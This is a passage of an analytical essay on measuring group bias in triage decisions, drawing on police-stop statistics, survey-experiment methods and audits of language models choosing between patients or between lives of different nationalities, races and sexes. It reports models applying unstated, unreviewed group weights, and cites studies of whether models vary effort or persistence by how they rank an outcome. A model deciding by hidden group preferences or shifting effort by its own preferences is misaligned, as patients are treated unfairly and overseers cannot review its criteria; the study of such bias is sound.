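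The size of the problem is clear from Jung and colleagues' analysis of 2.2 million police stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Three ways of comparing them gave different answers:

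- With no controls, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about 1.7 times the odds of a frisk.
- With controls for nearly everything officers had recorded beforehand, the figure fell to about 1.2.
- Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, it was about 2.

The full set of controls included details such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but were poor predictors of a weapon. For the last comparison, the researchers used all the available information, including race, to predict each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then controlled for that prediction alone. The odds ratio rose above the uncontrolled figure because, among the pedestrians police stopped, white people were more likely to be armed (2.7%, against 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

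A gap that remains after adjusting for risk does not prove that the decision-maker used race. Jung and colleagues also simulated stops in which race played no part in the decision to frisk, and still found risk-adjusted odds ratios of 1.6 and 1.7. The simulated officers responded to details that had little to do with weapons but were more common among minority pedestrians. American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a group whatever the intention.

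The New York data also contain a version of the third worked case. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians when the pedestrians were low-risk, but the reverse was true when they were high-risk. Which group was treated worse overall therefore depends on how one averages across levels of risk.

To apply this method to triage, a researcher would predict each patient's chance of survival and compare patients with the same chance. This works best when a decision has one measurable aim, as a frisk does, but triage can have several. If a hospital also legitimately considers urgency or life-years, adjusting only for survival brings back omitted-variable bias. The choice of controls therefore depends on which grounds for priority the researcher accepts, and that can't be determined statistically.

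### What a label leads the model to infer

Researchers who write their own cases can avoid part of this problem by assigning survival chances at random, so that the stated chances don't depend on the patient's group. But a language model's decision may also depend on details that the case doesn't mention and the model infers from the group label.

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) studies this problem in people. An experiment has information equivalence if changing the detail being tested does not change what readers believe about relevant background facts. The researchers asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. This changed what respondents believed about all ten background facts the researchers checked. For example, respondents thought the democracy was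 richer and more likely to be mostly Christian and allied with the United States. So if the two groups differ in their support for attacking the country, the difference need not be a reaction to democracy itself.

In the paired-choice model, an inference of this kind adds to the group coefficient:

measured g = preference for the group + b × (difference in the criterion that the label leads the model to infer)

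Suppose a language model with b = 0.8 treats patients in group X as 5 percentage points more likely to survive, although the prompt doesn't say they are. This adds 0.4 to the measured g. If the measured g is 0.8, only half of it is a preference for the group.

Life-years are a useful example because women outlive men on average. In one hypothetical case, a man and a woman, both 60, need the last bed. Each has a 70% chance of survival, and the case includes no information about what happens afterwards. The language model picks the woman 60% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. This result could come from a preference for women, or from a weight of 0.1 in log-odds on each extra year of life, no weight on sex, and an implicit estimate that the woman would live four years longer. Both explanations predict the same choices.

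The model may favour the woman because it assumes she would live longer. To test this, the researcher can add that either patient would live another 20 years after leaving intensive care. If the woman's share falls to 50%, the assumed life-years explain the difference. If it stays at 60%, either something else leads the model to favour her or the model did not take the new sentence into account. To check, the researcher can change the numbers so that the man would live four years longer than the woman. A model that responds only to life-years should now choose the man 60% of the time. One that responds only to sex should still choose the woman 60% of the time. A model that responds to both, with weights of 0.4 for sex and 0.1 for each year, should choose each patient half the time.

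*Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) describes a general form of this design, in which the experimenter provides a possible explanatory fact in some versions and withholds it in others. The label's controlled direct effect is the effect it still has when that fact is held fixed.

There is some direct evidence that labels change what language models infer about patients. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* describes an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. When the prompt described the patient as female instead of male, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the prognosis 0.043 of a point better on a five-point scale and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it 0.014 of a point worse, while GPT-5.4 showed no sex effects. Shifts of this size could explain only very small differences in priority.

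Two of the allocation experiments hint that the preference for women may come from assumed life-years, and that only a specific figure prevents that assumption. Gandhi and Balas stated equal prognosis and benefit only in general terms, and their model favoured women. Gibson and colleagues gave each patient's gain as a number, about 20 quality-adjusted life-years, and none of their four models' answers shifted meaningfully when the prompt specified which patient was female. But the experiments also used different models, and Gandhi and Balas forced a choice while Gibson and colleagues asked for probabilities, so either difference could explain the different results.

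A model may also keep inferring hardship after being told that patients are equal simply because the statement does not cover hardship. The model in Gandhi and Balas's study was much less likely to choose patients with high-status jobs, especially when the resource was a financial support package. The prompt said that the patients had equal clinical need, but it did not say that they had equal financial need. Gandhi and Balas suggest that the model may have inferred financial need from occupation. If so, it was applying a sensible criterion for financial aid.

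### The limits of stating the facts

Stating a fact about a person fixes what readers believe about that fact and closely related ones, but not about everything else. Dafoe and colleagues found this when they repeated an experiment on whether Americans would support welfare payments for applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. When respondents also saw an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker, their beliefs about the two women's work history and criminal record became more similar. They still judged the two women differently on how likely each was to have grown up poor or to have another child soon.

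An added fact can also prompt a new inference. If the case says that a 60-year-old woman will live no longer than a man of the same age, a reader who knows that women usually live longer may conclude that she is in worse health than most women. Making the patients' stated life-years equal would then introduce a difference in their assumed health.

Language models may also give the added fact too much weight. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, prompted GPT-4o-mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products. When they raised a price, the model also inferred higher prices for competing products and for the shopper's last purchase. Its simulated demand rose before it fell, whereas demand among nearly 1,000 human respondents fell as prices rose. Stating the competitor's price kept the model from guessing it but created a new distortion.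 In their Coca-Cola example, the simulated shoppers bought the drink only if it cost no more than the competing product. A triage model might likewise start deciding by life-years mainly because the researcher mentioned them.

An alternative is to make the label uninformative. Dafoe and colleagues did this with a story in which a country's president either survived an assassination attempt, so that democracy continued, or died, so that the army took over. Because chance decided the outcome, respondents drew fewer conclusions about the country's background. Gui and Toubia told the models directly that the price was random, which reduced prediction errors in every GPT model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. Researchers could similarly state in a triage prompt that they had assigned the patients' sexes at random. But this also reveals that the case is a test with no real patient, which may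 change the model's decision.

Mentioning a label in a prompt can also suggest that it matters. Gibson and colleagues gave the models the same social details either as an update after their first answer or in a fresh conversation. The size of the effect differed between the two in 16 of 32 comparisons. Three of the four models tended to shift towards the socially disadvantaged patient when their earlier answer was in the conversation, and mostly did not otherwise. The researchers attribute this to models treating a new sentence as relevant when it is the only change to a repeated question. Irrelevant additions, such as whether a case number was odd or even, had no such effect, so the models were not reacting to just any new text.

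A preference that rests on an inferred criterion isn't automatically acceptable. The use of life-years in triage is disputed, and a model that infers them from sex is judging a patient by a group average. Utah's health department also judged patients by a group average when it gave men extra points toward getting COVID-19 drugs, but it published the rule and had data to support it. A language model's inference may be wrong, and people may not know that the model is making one.

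### Can race be switched while all else stays the same?

All these methods assume that one can change a patient's group without changing anything else about the patient. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that for race this assumption is mistaken, not just hard to satisfy in practice. She sees racial categories as products of history, including slavery, colonisation and segregation, rather than biological traits. On this view, race affects what other facts about a person mean, so two people who differ "only" in race are not otherwise identical. An experiment that treats them as identical reduces race to outward signs such as skin colour or a name.

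Suppose a triage record includes a note that the patient once left an emergency department before seeing a doctor. For one patient, this may suggest that the complaint was minor. For another, from a group that hospitals have often treated badly, it may suggest long waits and good reasons for distrust. If a researcher changes the patient's race but keeps the note, it may therefore provide different evidence about the patient.

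Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it, as "cruel" does. A measured effect of race therefore cannot establish discrimination by itself. One also needs an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what fairness requires in that setting.

The most common reply is to study perceived race, because a researcher can change what a decision-maker believes about a patient's race but not the race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. They add that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so such studies could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

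This reply is stronger for language models than for people, because the text is the model's only information about the patient, and a researcher can replace one word and leave the rest unchanged. But the objection still applies to the text's meaning. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that although such an edit to the wording is exact, the resulting shift in meaning is not. The edit may also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the patient's group. When Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Both figures count changes in any direction, so neither measures a consistent preference for one group, as g does.

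Dafoe and colleagues accept part of the objection. They found it hard to imagine a process that would assign race as if at random, partly because race is not a clearly defined trait that one could manipulate. They suggest treating the label as information and holding constant, as far as possible, the beliefs through which it might influence a decision. In triage, a researcher could state the patients' prognosis, then life-years, then financial circumstances, and see how much of the label's effect remains.

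This narrower approach is defensible as long as researchers describe g as the effect of a particular label in a particular text, not the effect of race. It also limits what they can conclude when g is zero, because the model that favours privately insured patients has a g of zero once the equation includes insurance, but still gives the bed to group X more often.

Another reply is to trace the routes by which race affects a decision and judge each one separately. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) considers whether this approach, known as path-specific effects, could answer Kohler-Hausmann. The approach can capture more of what race involves than a direct effect does, but someone has to decide which routes are fair. If a language model infers hardship from a patient's race and therefore raises the patient's priority, a defender of redress might call that route fair, but a doctor who followed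 it would have been acting unlawfully under Germany's 2022 statute.

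## Choices between lives with no clinical detail

Some experiments leave out the clinical facts and ask a language model which group of people it would rather see saved. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This is an exchange rate, the number of lives in one group that a model's choices imply are worth one life in another. The researchers calculated the figure from thousands of one-letter answers, and GPT-4o never produced it itself.

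### From one-letter answers to exchange rates

Each prompt described two outcomes, such as a certain number of people from a particular country being saved from terminal illness, and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and in both orders, so that a tendency to answer "A" would average out.

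They then fitted a random-utility model, which assumes that each outcome has a score that varies somewhat from one answer to the next. The score of outcome x has an average μ_x and a spread σ_x, and the chance that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. The fitting procedure searches for the averages and spreads that best reproduce the choices. It doesn't require comparing every pair, and concentrates on outcomes with close scores or few comparisons so far.

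Finally, they fitted a curve for each country that relates the score to the number of people saved, N:

score = a × ln(N) + c

Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 raises the score as much as going from 10 to 100. The slope a sets how much the score rises with the number of lives, and c is the score for saving one person from that country. The exchange rate comes from the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same score. If both curves have the same slope, one Japanese life is worth e^((c_Japan − c_US)/a) American lives.

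The exchange rate depends heavily on the slope. Suppose that c is 0.46 higher for Japan and the combined spread is 1, so the model prefers one Japanese person to one American 68% of the time. The exchange rate is 1.6 if the slope is 1 and 10 if the slope is 0.2, although the preference between two individuals is the same in both cases. With the lower slope, the model responds less to the number of lives, and would save ten Americans over one American only 68% of the time. Like a high ratio of g to b in the paired-choice model, a high exchange rate can therefore reflect a strong group preference, a weak response to the criterion (here, the number of lives), or both.

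### Which criterion would produce this order?

GPT-4o valued lives from Nigeria most, followed by those from Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It valued one Nigerian life about as much as 20 American lives.

Urgency and chance of survival, the most widely accepted grounds for priority, can't explain this. They are the same for everyone in the question, since all have a terminal illness and whichever group is chosen is certain to be saved.

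Ranking the countries by expected life-years gained would give roughly the reverse order. If the patients are the same age, someone in Japan can expect to gain the most years and someone in Nigeria the fewest. The six rich countries at the bottom of the list happen to follow life expectancy, from Japan down to the United States, but a difference of about five years at birth could not justify a rate of ten to one. The model may have assumed younger patients in Nigeria, where the population is much younger, but the same assumption should have put the United States above Japan, because Americans are also younger on average than Japanese people.

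Concern for the worse off fits GPT-4o's ranking much better, because ordering the eleven countries from poorest to richest by income per person gives almost exactly the same list. Some ethicists would defend giving priority to people disadvantaged by poverty, but the prompt did not include anyone's income. The model would have had to infer it from a national average, and so would favour a wealthy Nigerian over a poor American.

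Other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4o also valued one atheist life at roughly ten Christian lives, which is hard to attribute to concern for the poor when so many Christians live in poor countries. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the method with seven newer models and listed the three highest-scoring and three lowest outcomes for countries for each model. Most of the countries at the top were poor, including Ethiopia, Sudan and Yemen. Russia and Saudi Arabia each appeared at the bottom for five of the seven models, and North Korea, which is very poor, for one. The models may have been responding partly to the reputation of a country's government. These lists don't isolate nationality, though, because every top outcome saved 60 people and every bottom outcome saved one.

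### Whether the model had to choose whom to save

One critic reran the experiment with the released code and argued that GPT-4o may not have been choosing who would live. The prompt didn't say that the people in the other option would die, so a model could pick the more welcome of two pieces of news.

The critic gave the example that news of someone surviving malaria is good if the person is in Nigeria but more ambiguous if they are in the United States, where malaria is rare and the case might point to an outbreak. A person could prefer the news from Nigeria without thinking that Nigerian lives matter more.

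To remove the ambiguity, the critic added the deaths to each option. Instead of choosing between 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims saved, for instance, the model now chose between two outcomes in which one group was saved and the other died. GPT-4o's exchange rates shrank:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | About 12 | About 2 |
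| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the three countries stayed the same. The critic was unsure whether the last figure differed from 1 by more than noise.

The paper's first author replied that the researchers had meant the model to compare each outcome with an assumed baseline, but agreed that they should have been clearer about whether the options were mutually exclusive. He rejected the malaria comparison because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses, and said that adding "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the size of the scores. The critic responded that the published figure came from a version without those words, judging by the released code.

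The critic's explanation may be wrong, since the added deaths could have changed the answers for another reason, such as by making the stakes more vivid. But the result still undermines the published numbers. If GPT-4o traded American for Japanese lives at a fixed rate, spelling out the trade should not have cut that rate by nearly three-quarters.

Mazeika and colleagues did test other changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question among software logs. The scores from the different versions correlated closely. This correlation is good evidence that the scores are not random, but weaker evidence for any particular exchange rate, because it can stay high across many outcomes while the gap between two countries shrinks.

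### Ties, neutral answers and reasoning

If GPT-4o answers "A" whichever country is listed first, it is also unclear whether it has any preference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models answer this way when they are indifferent but have to choose. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. The fitted scores also predicted held-out choices better when the researchers counted "always A" answers as a 50–50 split.

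This is a good defence of averaging over both orders. The model that gave two nurses identical scores and then always assigned Candidate A behaved in much the same way. But the defence doesn't show that a model allowed to declare a tie would act on the small preferences that remain after averaging.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o that option. They first asked it to rate its preferences among the same eleven countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it again ranked some countries above others. When they added a middle point labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. They conclude that the forced choice largely produced the hierarchy.

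GPT-4o may instead have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer and given it whenever it could. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. Both explanations predict that the model will choose the midpoint every time, so this experiment can't distinguish between them. The leaning did disappear when the model could choose a tie, an option a hospital could provide.

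The effect also appears to weaken when models reason before answering. In the same discussion with the critic, the first author said that this brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared the original rates to snap judgements and accepted that the models do not have a single set of values across all settings.

Reasoning does not make such choices stable, though. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models which of two groups to save from death. The groups had between one and ten members and differed in sex, age, wealth, handedness or nationality (American or Nigerian). Adding a short cue, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one group, shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average, whereas simply repeating the questions shifted them by about 1.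 With reasoning switched on, appeals from the user had less effect, but examples in which one group had been chosen had more effect. The cues could also backfire, and for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 75% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue.

### Race, sex and choice of words in newer models

An independent rerun in October 2025 applied a similar method to newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that a white life was worth one-eighth of a Black life and one-eighteenth of a South Asian life. GPT-5's choices weighted most races almost equally but white lives at one-twentieth of the others, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to weighting lives equally by both race and sex.

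Differences by sex were smaller and generally favoured women. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two-thirds of a woman's, while GPT-5 Mini valued one woman's life as much as 4.35 men's. Women's few extra years of life expectancy could explain a small part of the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none of it for GPT-5 Mini.

The results on immigration show how much the wording of a label can matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable of the immigration-related groups and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable. Because the two labels describe the same people, no criterion based on need, benefit or disadvantage could rank them so far apart. The model must have been responding to something else the words convey, perhaps the politics of the people who use them. "White" and "Christian" may carry similar associations in the text from which models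 learn. The earlier objection about wording also applies to the rerun, so its ratios are no more reliable as measures of size than the original ones.

### Whether models act on these rankings

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. The seven models' rankings were consistent enough to predict, on average, 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low, such as saving a certain number of people from a particular country.

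Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, ignoring ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. When explicitly urged to make an effort, the models produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time, so they could do better. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

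This is strong evidence against the view that the rankings are desires that drive everything a model does. It is much weaker evidence about triage, because giving someone the last bed is a choice and the writing test measured effort. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with nothing at stake, yet they almost always gave a higher score to saving more people from a given group. The writing test therefore missed a preference that clearly affects their choices, and it could miss a preference between nationalities in the same way.

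Other evidence on behaviour is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but did not consistently predict how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models persisted longer or shorter at a task that would lead to a donation depending on who would receive it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their final moves in games. The size of the error in the predicted payoffs to the other player varied with the game and the model.

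### What the rates predict about triage

At a rate of ten to one, GPT-4o would value one Japanese life as much as ten American lives. If it also counted a 10% chance of saving someone as a tenth of a life, it would give the last intensive-care bed to a Japanese patient with a 9% chance of survival over an American with an 80% chance. At the rate of 1.7 found after rewording, the Japanese patient would need a chance of at least 47%. Neither experiment tested these predictions, because neither included a chance of survival.

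Both predictions may overstate the effect. When Gibson and colleagues stated the medical benefits explicitly, social labels had no meaningful effect on models' choices once the gap in benefit between patients was large enough. They tested different models and labels, so this doesn't rule out a large nationality effect in GPT-4o, but it suggests that a rate measured without clinical facts may not hold when those facts are added.

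The direction of a preference is a better guide than its size. GPT-4o still ranked Nigeria above Japan and Japan above the United States when the critic reworded the question, and several newer models also favoured people from poorer countries. A researcher testing a triage system would have good reason to include nationality in the tests, and to start with patients who have similar prospects, since a small preference could decide between them. The rates are least informative about urgency ratings, because there the model assesses one patient at a time instead of choosing between patients.

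## Choices between patients stated to be clinically equal

The exchange-rate experiments left out clinical facts. Researchers can instead put the patients in clinical equipoise, so that no clinical criterion favours either of them. In the paired-choice equation, S_A then equals S_B, so the term b × (S_A − S_B) is zero however much weight the model gives to survival. Putting each group first equally often cancels the position term. If nothing else affects the choice, the model should pick each group half the time, so any consistent preference for one group must come from something other than the stated clinical facts.

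Weak preferences are also easiest to see in a tie. With b = 0.8, a label worth two points of survival raises a patient's chance of getting the bed from 50% to 54%. If that patient's chance of survival is 30 points lower than the other's, the same label raises it from 8% to just under 10%.

Hospitals face ties too, because triage scores are coarse. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) simulates a triage policy from March 2020 that sorts patients into four bands by how badly their organs are failing. In the last band with places left, the youngest age category goes first, and a lottery settles any remaining ties. Patients with the same score can still have different prospects, so a tie may only mean that the hospital lacks the information to tell them apart. An experiment can state that the prospects are equal, but the model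 may still decide as if they differ.

### An audit of one OpenAI model

Gandhi and Balas used this logic in an experiment on 8 October 2025, when they gave 30,618 comparisons to gpt-5-chat-latest, a version of GPT-5. They described each patient by age, gender, race, grooming, occupation, connections to the institution's leadership, public profile and history of donations. The possible combinations of these eight details make 8,748 patients, whom the researchers shuffled into 4,374 pairs for each of seven scenarios. The model had to choose Patient A, listed first, or Patient B.

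Because every combination occurs, race is not correlated with occupation or age in these data, and a regression can separate their effects. Gandhi and Balas's version of the paired-choice equation has separate coefficients for A's details and B's, so a detail can matter more in one position than in the other. The odds ratios in the table below are averaged over the two positions, and the last column gives the change from an even chance.

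| Detail of the patient | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.72 | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
| Dishevelled | Casually dressed | 1.93 | +3.8 |
| Aged 30 | Aged 60 | 1.06 | +0.4 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 0.68 | −2.6 |
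| High-status job | Hourly or service worker | 0.06 | −19.5 |
| Friend of the leadership | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| Major donor | Not a donor | 0.09 | −18.0 |

All these effects are statistically significant except the comparison between ages 30 and 60. The 95% confidence interval for Indigenous patients runs from 14.9 to 18.3. It is narrow because one model answered thousands of questions on one day, and it does not show how other models would answer.

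Some differences were very consistent in direction. Black patients had higher odds of being chosen than white patients in all seven scenarios, and women had higher odds than men. High-status jobs lowered patients' odds in every scenario, and this was still true when the category was split into its five occupations. Surgeons' odds fell less than those of chief executives, bankers, hedge fund managers and lawyers, but were still less than a tenth of an hourly worker's.

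### Why an odds ratio of 16 gives 81%

An odds ratio of 16.48 would raise an even chance of selection to 94% for the Indigenous patient (16.48 / 17.48). Gandhi and Balas calculate 80.7%. As with the result for women, the difference comes mainly from the model's tendency to choose Patient A.

The model chose Patient A in 76.6% of all comparisons, but an order effect of that size is too small to account for the gap. It would give the Indigenous patient a 98% chance of being chosen in first position and 83% in second, an average of 91%. The 76.6% comes from pairs of patients who differed in several details, and those details often outweighed the order. The order effect must have been stronger between patients with the same details. If the first of two such patients is chosen 91% of the time, an Indigenous patient is chosen 99% of the time in first position and 62% in second, an average of 80.7%.

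This is still an approximation. An odds ratio of 0.064 for a high-status job is about as far below 1 as 16.48 is above it, but it lowers the chance by 19.5 points, whereas 16.48 raises it by 30.7. Both calculations use the same position terms, so the difference must arise because the details had different effects in first and second position. Gandhi and Balas found such asymmetries in 13 of their 17 comparisons.

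When the patients were alike, the order of the two descriptions determined roughly nine in ten choices, and no ethical principle supports that. The percentage-point figures assume that each patient is equally likely to be listed first. If a hospital always listed patients by arrival time, the effect of race would depend on who had arrived first.

### Favouritism, redress or doubt about the equality

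Unprincipled favouritism towards some groups would fit the results for race and sex. But explaining the rest of the table this way would require several separate preferences, such as one for dishevelled patients and another against donors.

An unstated priority for the disadvantaged would explain much more of the pattern. It would raise the chances of groups that have faced discrimination and of people who look neglected, and lower those of people with money or connections. But it doesn't explain why unemployed patients had only about two-thirds the odds of patients in hourly work, who are usually better off. This effect is small compared with the penalty for high status, but a consistent priority for the disadvantaged would produce the opposite effect. Patients who made small regular donations were also chosen less often than non-donors (odds ratio 0.71), although a small donation is little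 evidence of privilege.

Gandhi and Balas accept that some ethical frameworks could defend a priority for disadvantaged patients. Their main objection is that nobody had specified or reviewed the weights the model applied. *Simulating Ethics* (2025), which has language models debate medical dilemmas, includes an example of an openly stated rule. Patients who tie for the last ventilator enter a lottery, in which people from the most deprived fifth of the population get one extra ticket, as do front-line health staff. In a draw between two patients, one extra ticket doubles the odds, while the GPT-5 model's odds ratio for a Black patient is equivalent to eight tickets against one.

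The model may also have inferred that the patients were not clinically equal, which could explain the results for age. A model that counted life-years should have favoured patients of 30 over patients of 60, but its choices between those ages were almost even, and only the 90-year-olds were at a disadvantage. The model may have applied a fair-innings rule with a threshold somewhere above 60, or it may have inferred that a 90-year-old would benefit less than the prompt stated. Gandhi and Balas write that the disadvantage cannot be attributed, within the prompt, to a poorer prognosis. They are right that the prompt doesn't justify assuming a poorer prognosis, but the model may still have inferred one.

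*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of inferred need. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, to give an appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender (not transgender) candidate. The first prompts contained no clinical details. Both GPT models and both Gemini models gave the transgender candidate more appointments for mental health care and for tests for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. Most models favoured the cisgender candidate for gynaecology and breast care. A general preference for one group would not reverse with the type of care.

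Hirsch and colleagues then gave both candidates symptoms that a doctor had rated as equally urgent. The preference shrank but did not disappear. Part of it seems to have come from guesses about need, which the clinical information replaced. The rest comes from guesses that the symptoms did not correct, or from something else.

Gandhi and Balas's results only partly resemble this. The odds ratio for Black patients varied with the service, from 5.8 for an early specialist appointment to 14.2 for fast access to behavioural health care. If the model had been guessing separately about the need for each service, the ratio might have fallen below 1 for some of them, but it never did. A loose priority for the disadvantaged, combined with guesses about need, probably explains these results better than favouritism alone, though the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

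The choice of scenarios adds to the difficulty. None involves a ventilator or an intensive-care bed. The seven scenarios concern a specialist appointment, behavioural health care, a complex-care team, home monitoring, intensive social work, a grant for rehabilitation technology and a financial support package. Social hardship is arguably a proper reason to assign someone a social worker, and the prompt made the patients equal only in clinical need, prognosis and benefit. The specialist appointment is the closest to triage, and its odds ratio for Black patients was the lowest, though still large at 5.8.

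Stating that both patients have the same income, housing and access to care would show how much of the race effect comes from hardship inferred from race. Any remaining effect could reflect either favouritism or a principle of redress for whole groups.

### When the model may draw lots

A forced choice also rules out a lottery, which some official guidance recommends for ties. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) let 12 models choose a lottery, and tested seven of them with reasoning both on and off. Two patients needed the same kidney. Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs but had since stopped, and the prompt gave both the same prospect of recovery and the same life expectancy. The models could choose Patient A, Patient B or a random decision.

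The models took the random option in 82.6% of trials. In the human study that supplied the scenarios, 67.6% of participants gave the kidney to Patient A. The models held Patient B responsible for the behaviour, but rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair than the human participants did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

The wording of the third option made some difference. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the question with five of the models and four labels:

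| Label of the third option | Share of trials in which the models took it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The first three labels describe a lottery, and the models used them at similar rates. Declining leaves open who gets the kidney, which may be why the models did it less often. An audit that offers refusal as the only alternative to picking a patient could therefore underestimate how often a model would treat two patients as tied.

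The setting affected the models' choices about as much as the label did. In the main experiment, the models answered many similar scenarios in one conversation, and the same questionnaire asked whether it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's behaviour. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. The models also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the third option every time in the test of labels, while Llama 4 Scout never randomised in the main experiment and almost always chose Patient A. Patient A did not have the harmful habit and also came first, so choosing A could reflect either blame for Patient B's behaviour or a preference for the first patient.

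These results do not apply directly to race or sex, because the patients differed only in past behaviour. Models choose at random less often when there is a reason to prefer one patient. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that models rarely flipped a coin between kidney patients who differed in other ways, such as age or general health. People also tend to give patients unequal chances in a lottery. In a survey of 301 people about two patients of different ages, reported in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources* (Yang, Melkonyan and Safra, 2025), 17% favoured equal chances, 63% favoured the younger patient and 20% the older.

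A lottery option could still greatly reduce the effect that Gandhi and Balas measured. If their model drew lots in 82.6% of ties between a Black and a white patient and chose as it usually does in the rest, the Black patient's chance would be 53% instead of 66%. If it drew lots at the lower rate of 64%, the chance would be 56%. No one has tested whether that model would draw lots so often when the patients differ by race.

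### Once the patients are no longer equal

When patients are clinically equal, even a slight preference can decide between them. One model might favour Black patients in every tie but never pass over a white patient whose chance of survival was even one percentage point higher. Another might favour Black patients even over white patients whose chance was 20 points higher. Both would produce the same results in an experiment like Gandhi and Balas's, although only the second would choose patients who were much less likely to survive.

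Evidence from hiring suggests that the first pattern can occur. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) measured how often models picked a candidate whose qualifications did not justify the choice. Between equally qualified candidates, the rate was 0.14 for white men and averaged 0.24 for the other groups. When the qualifications differed, the rates were similar across groups.

Results from medical choices support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, asked 20 models to choose between people whose files differed in content as well as in gender. Each pair appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped. Across 12 favourable decisions, such as promotions and university places, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. Only the two medical decisions, one between triage notes and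 one between transplant candidates, showed no significant gender preference. The clinical content may have settled most of those cases. But Rozado did not test clinically equal patients, so the results can't rule out that the models had no gender preference in medicine. Opposite preferences in different models could also have cancelled out in the total.

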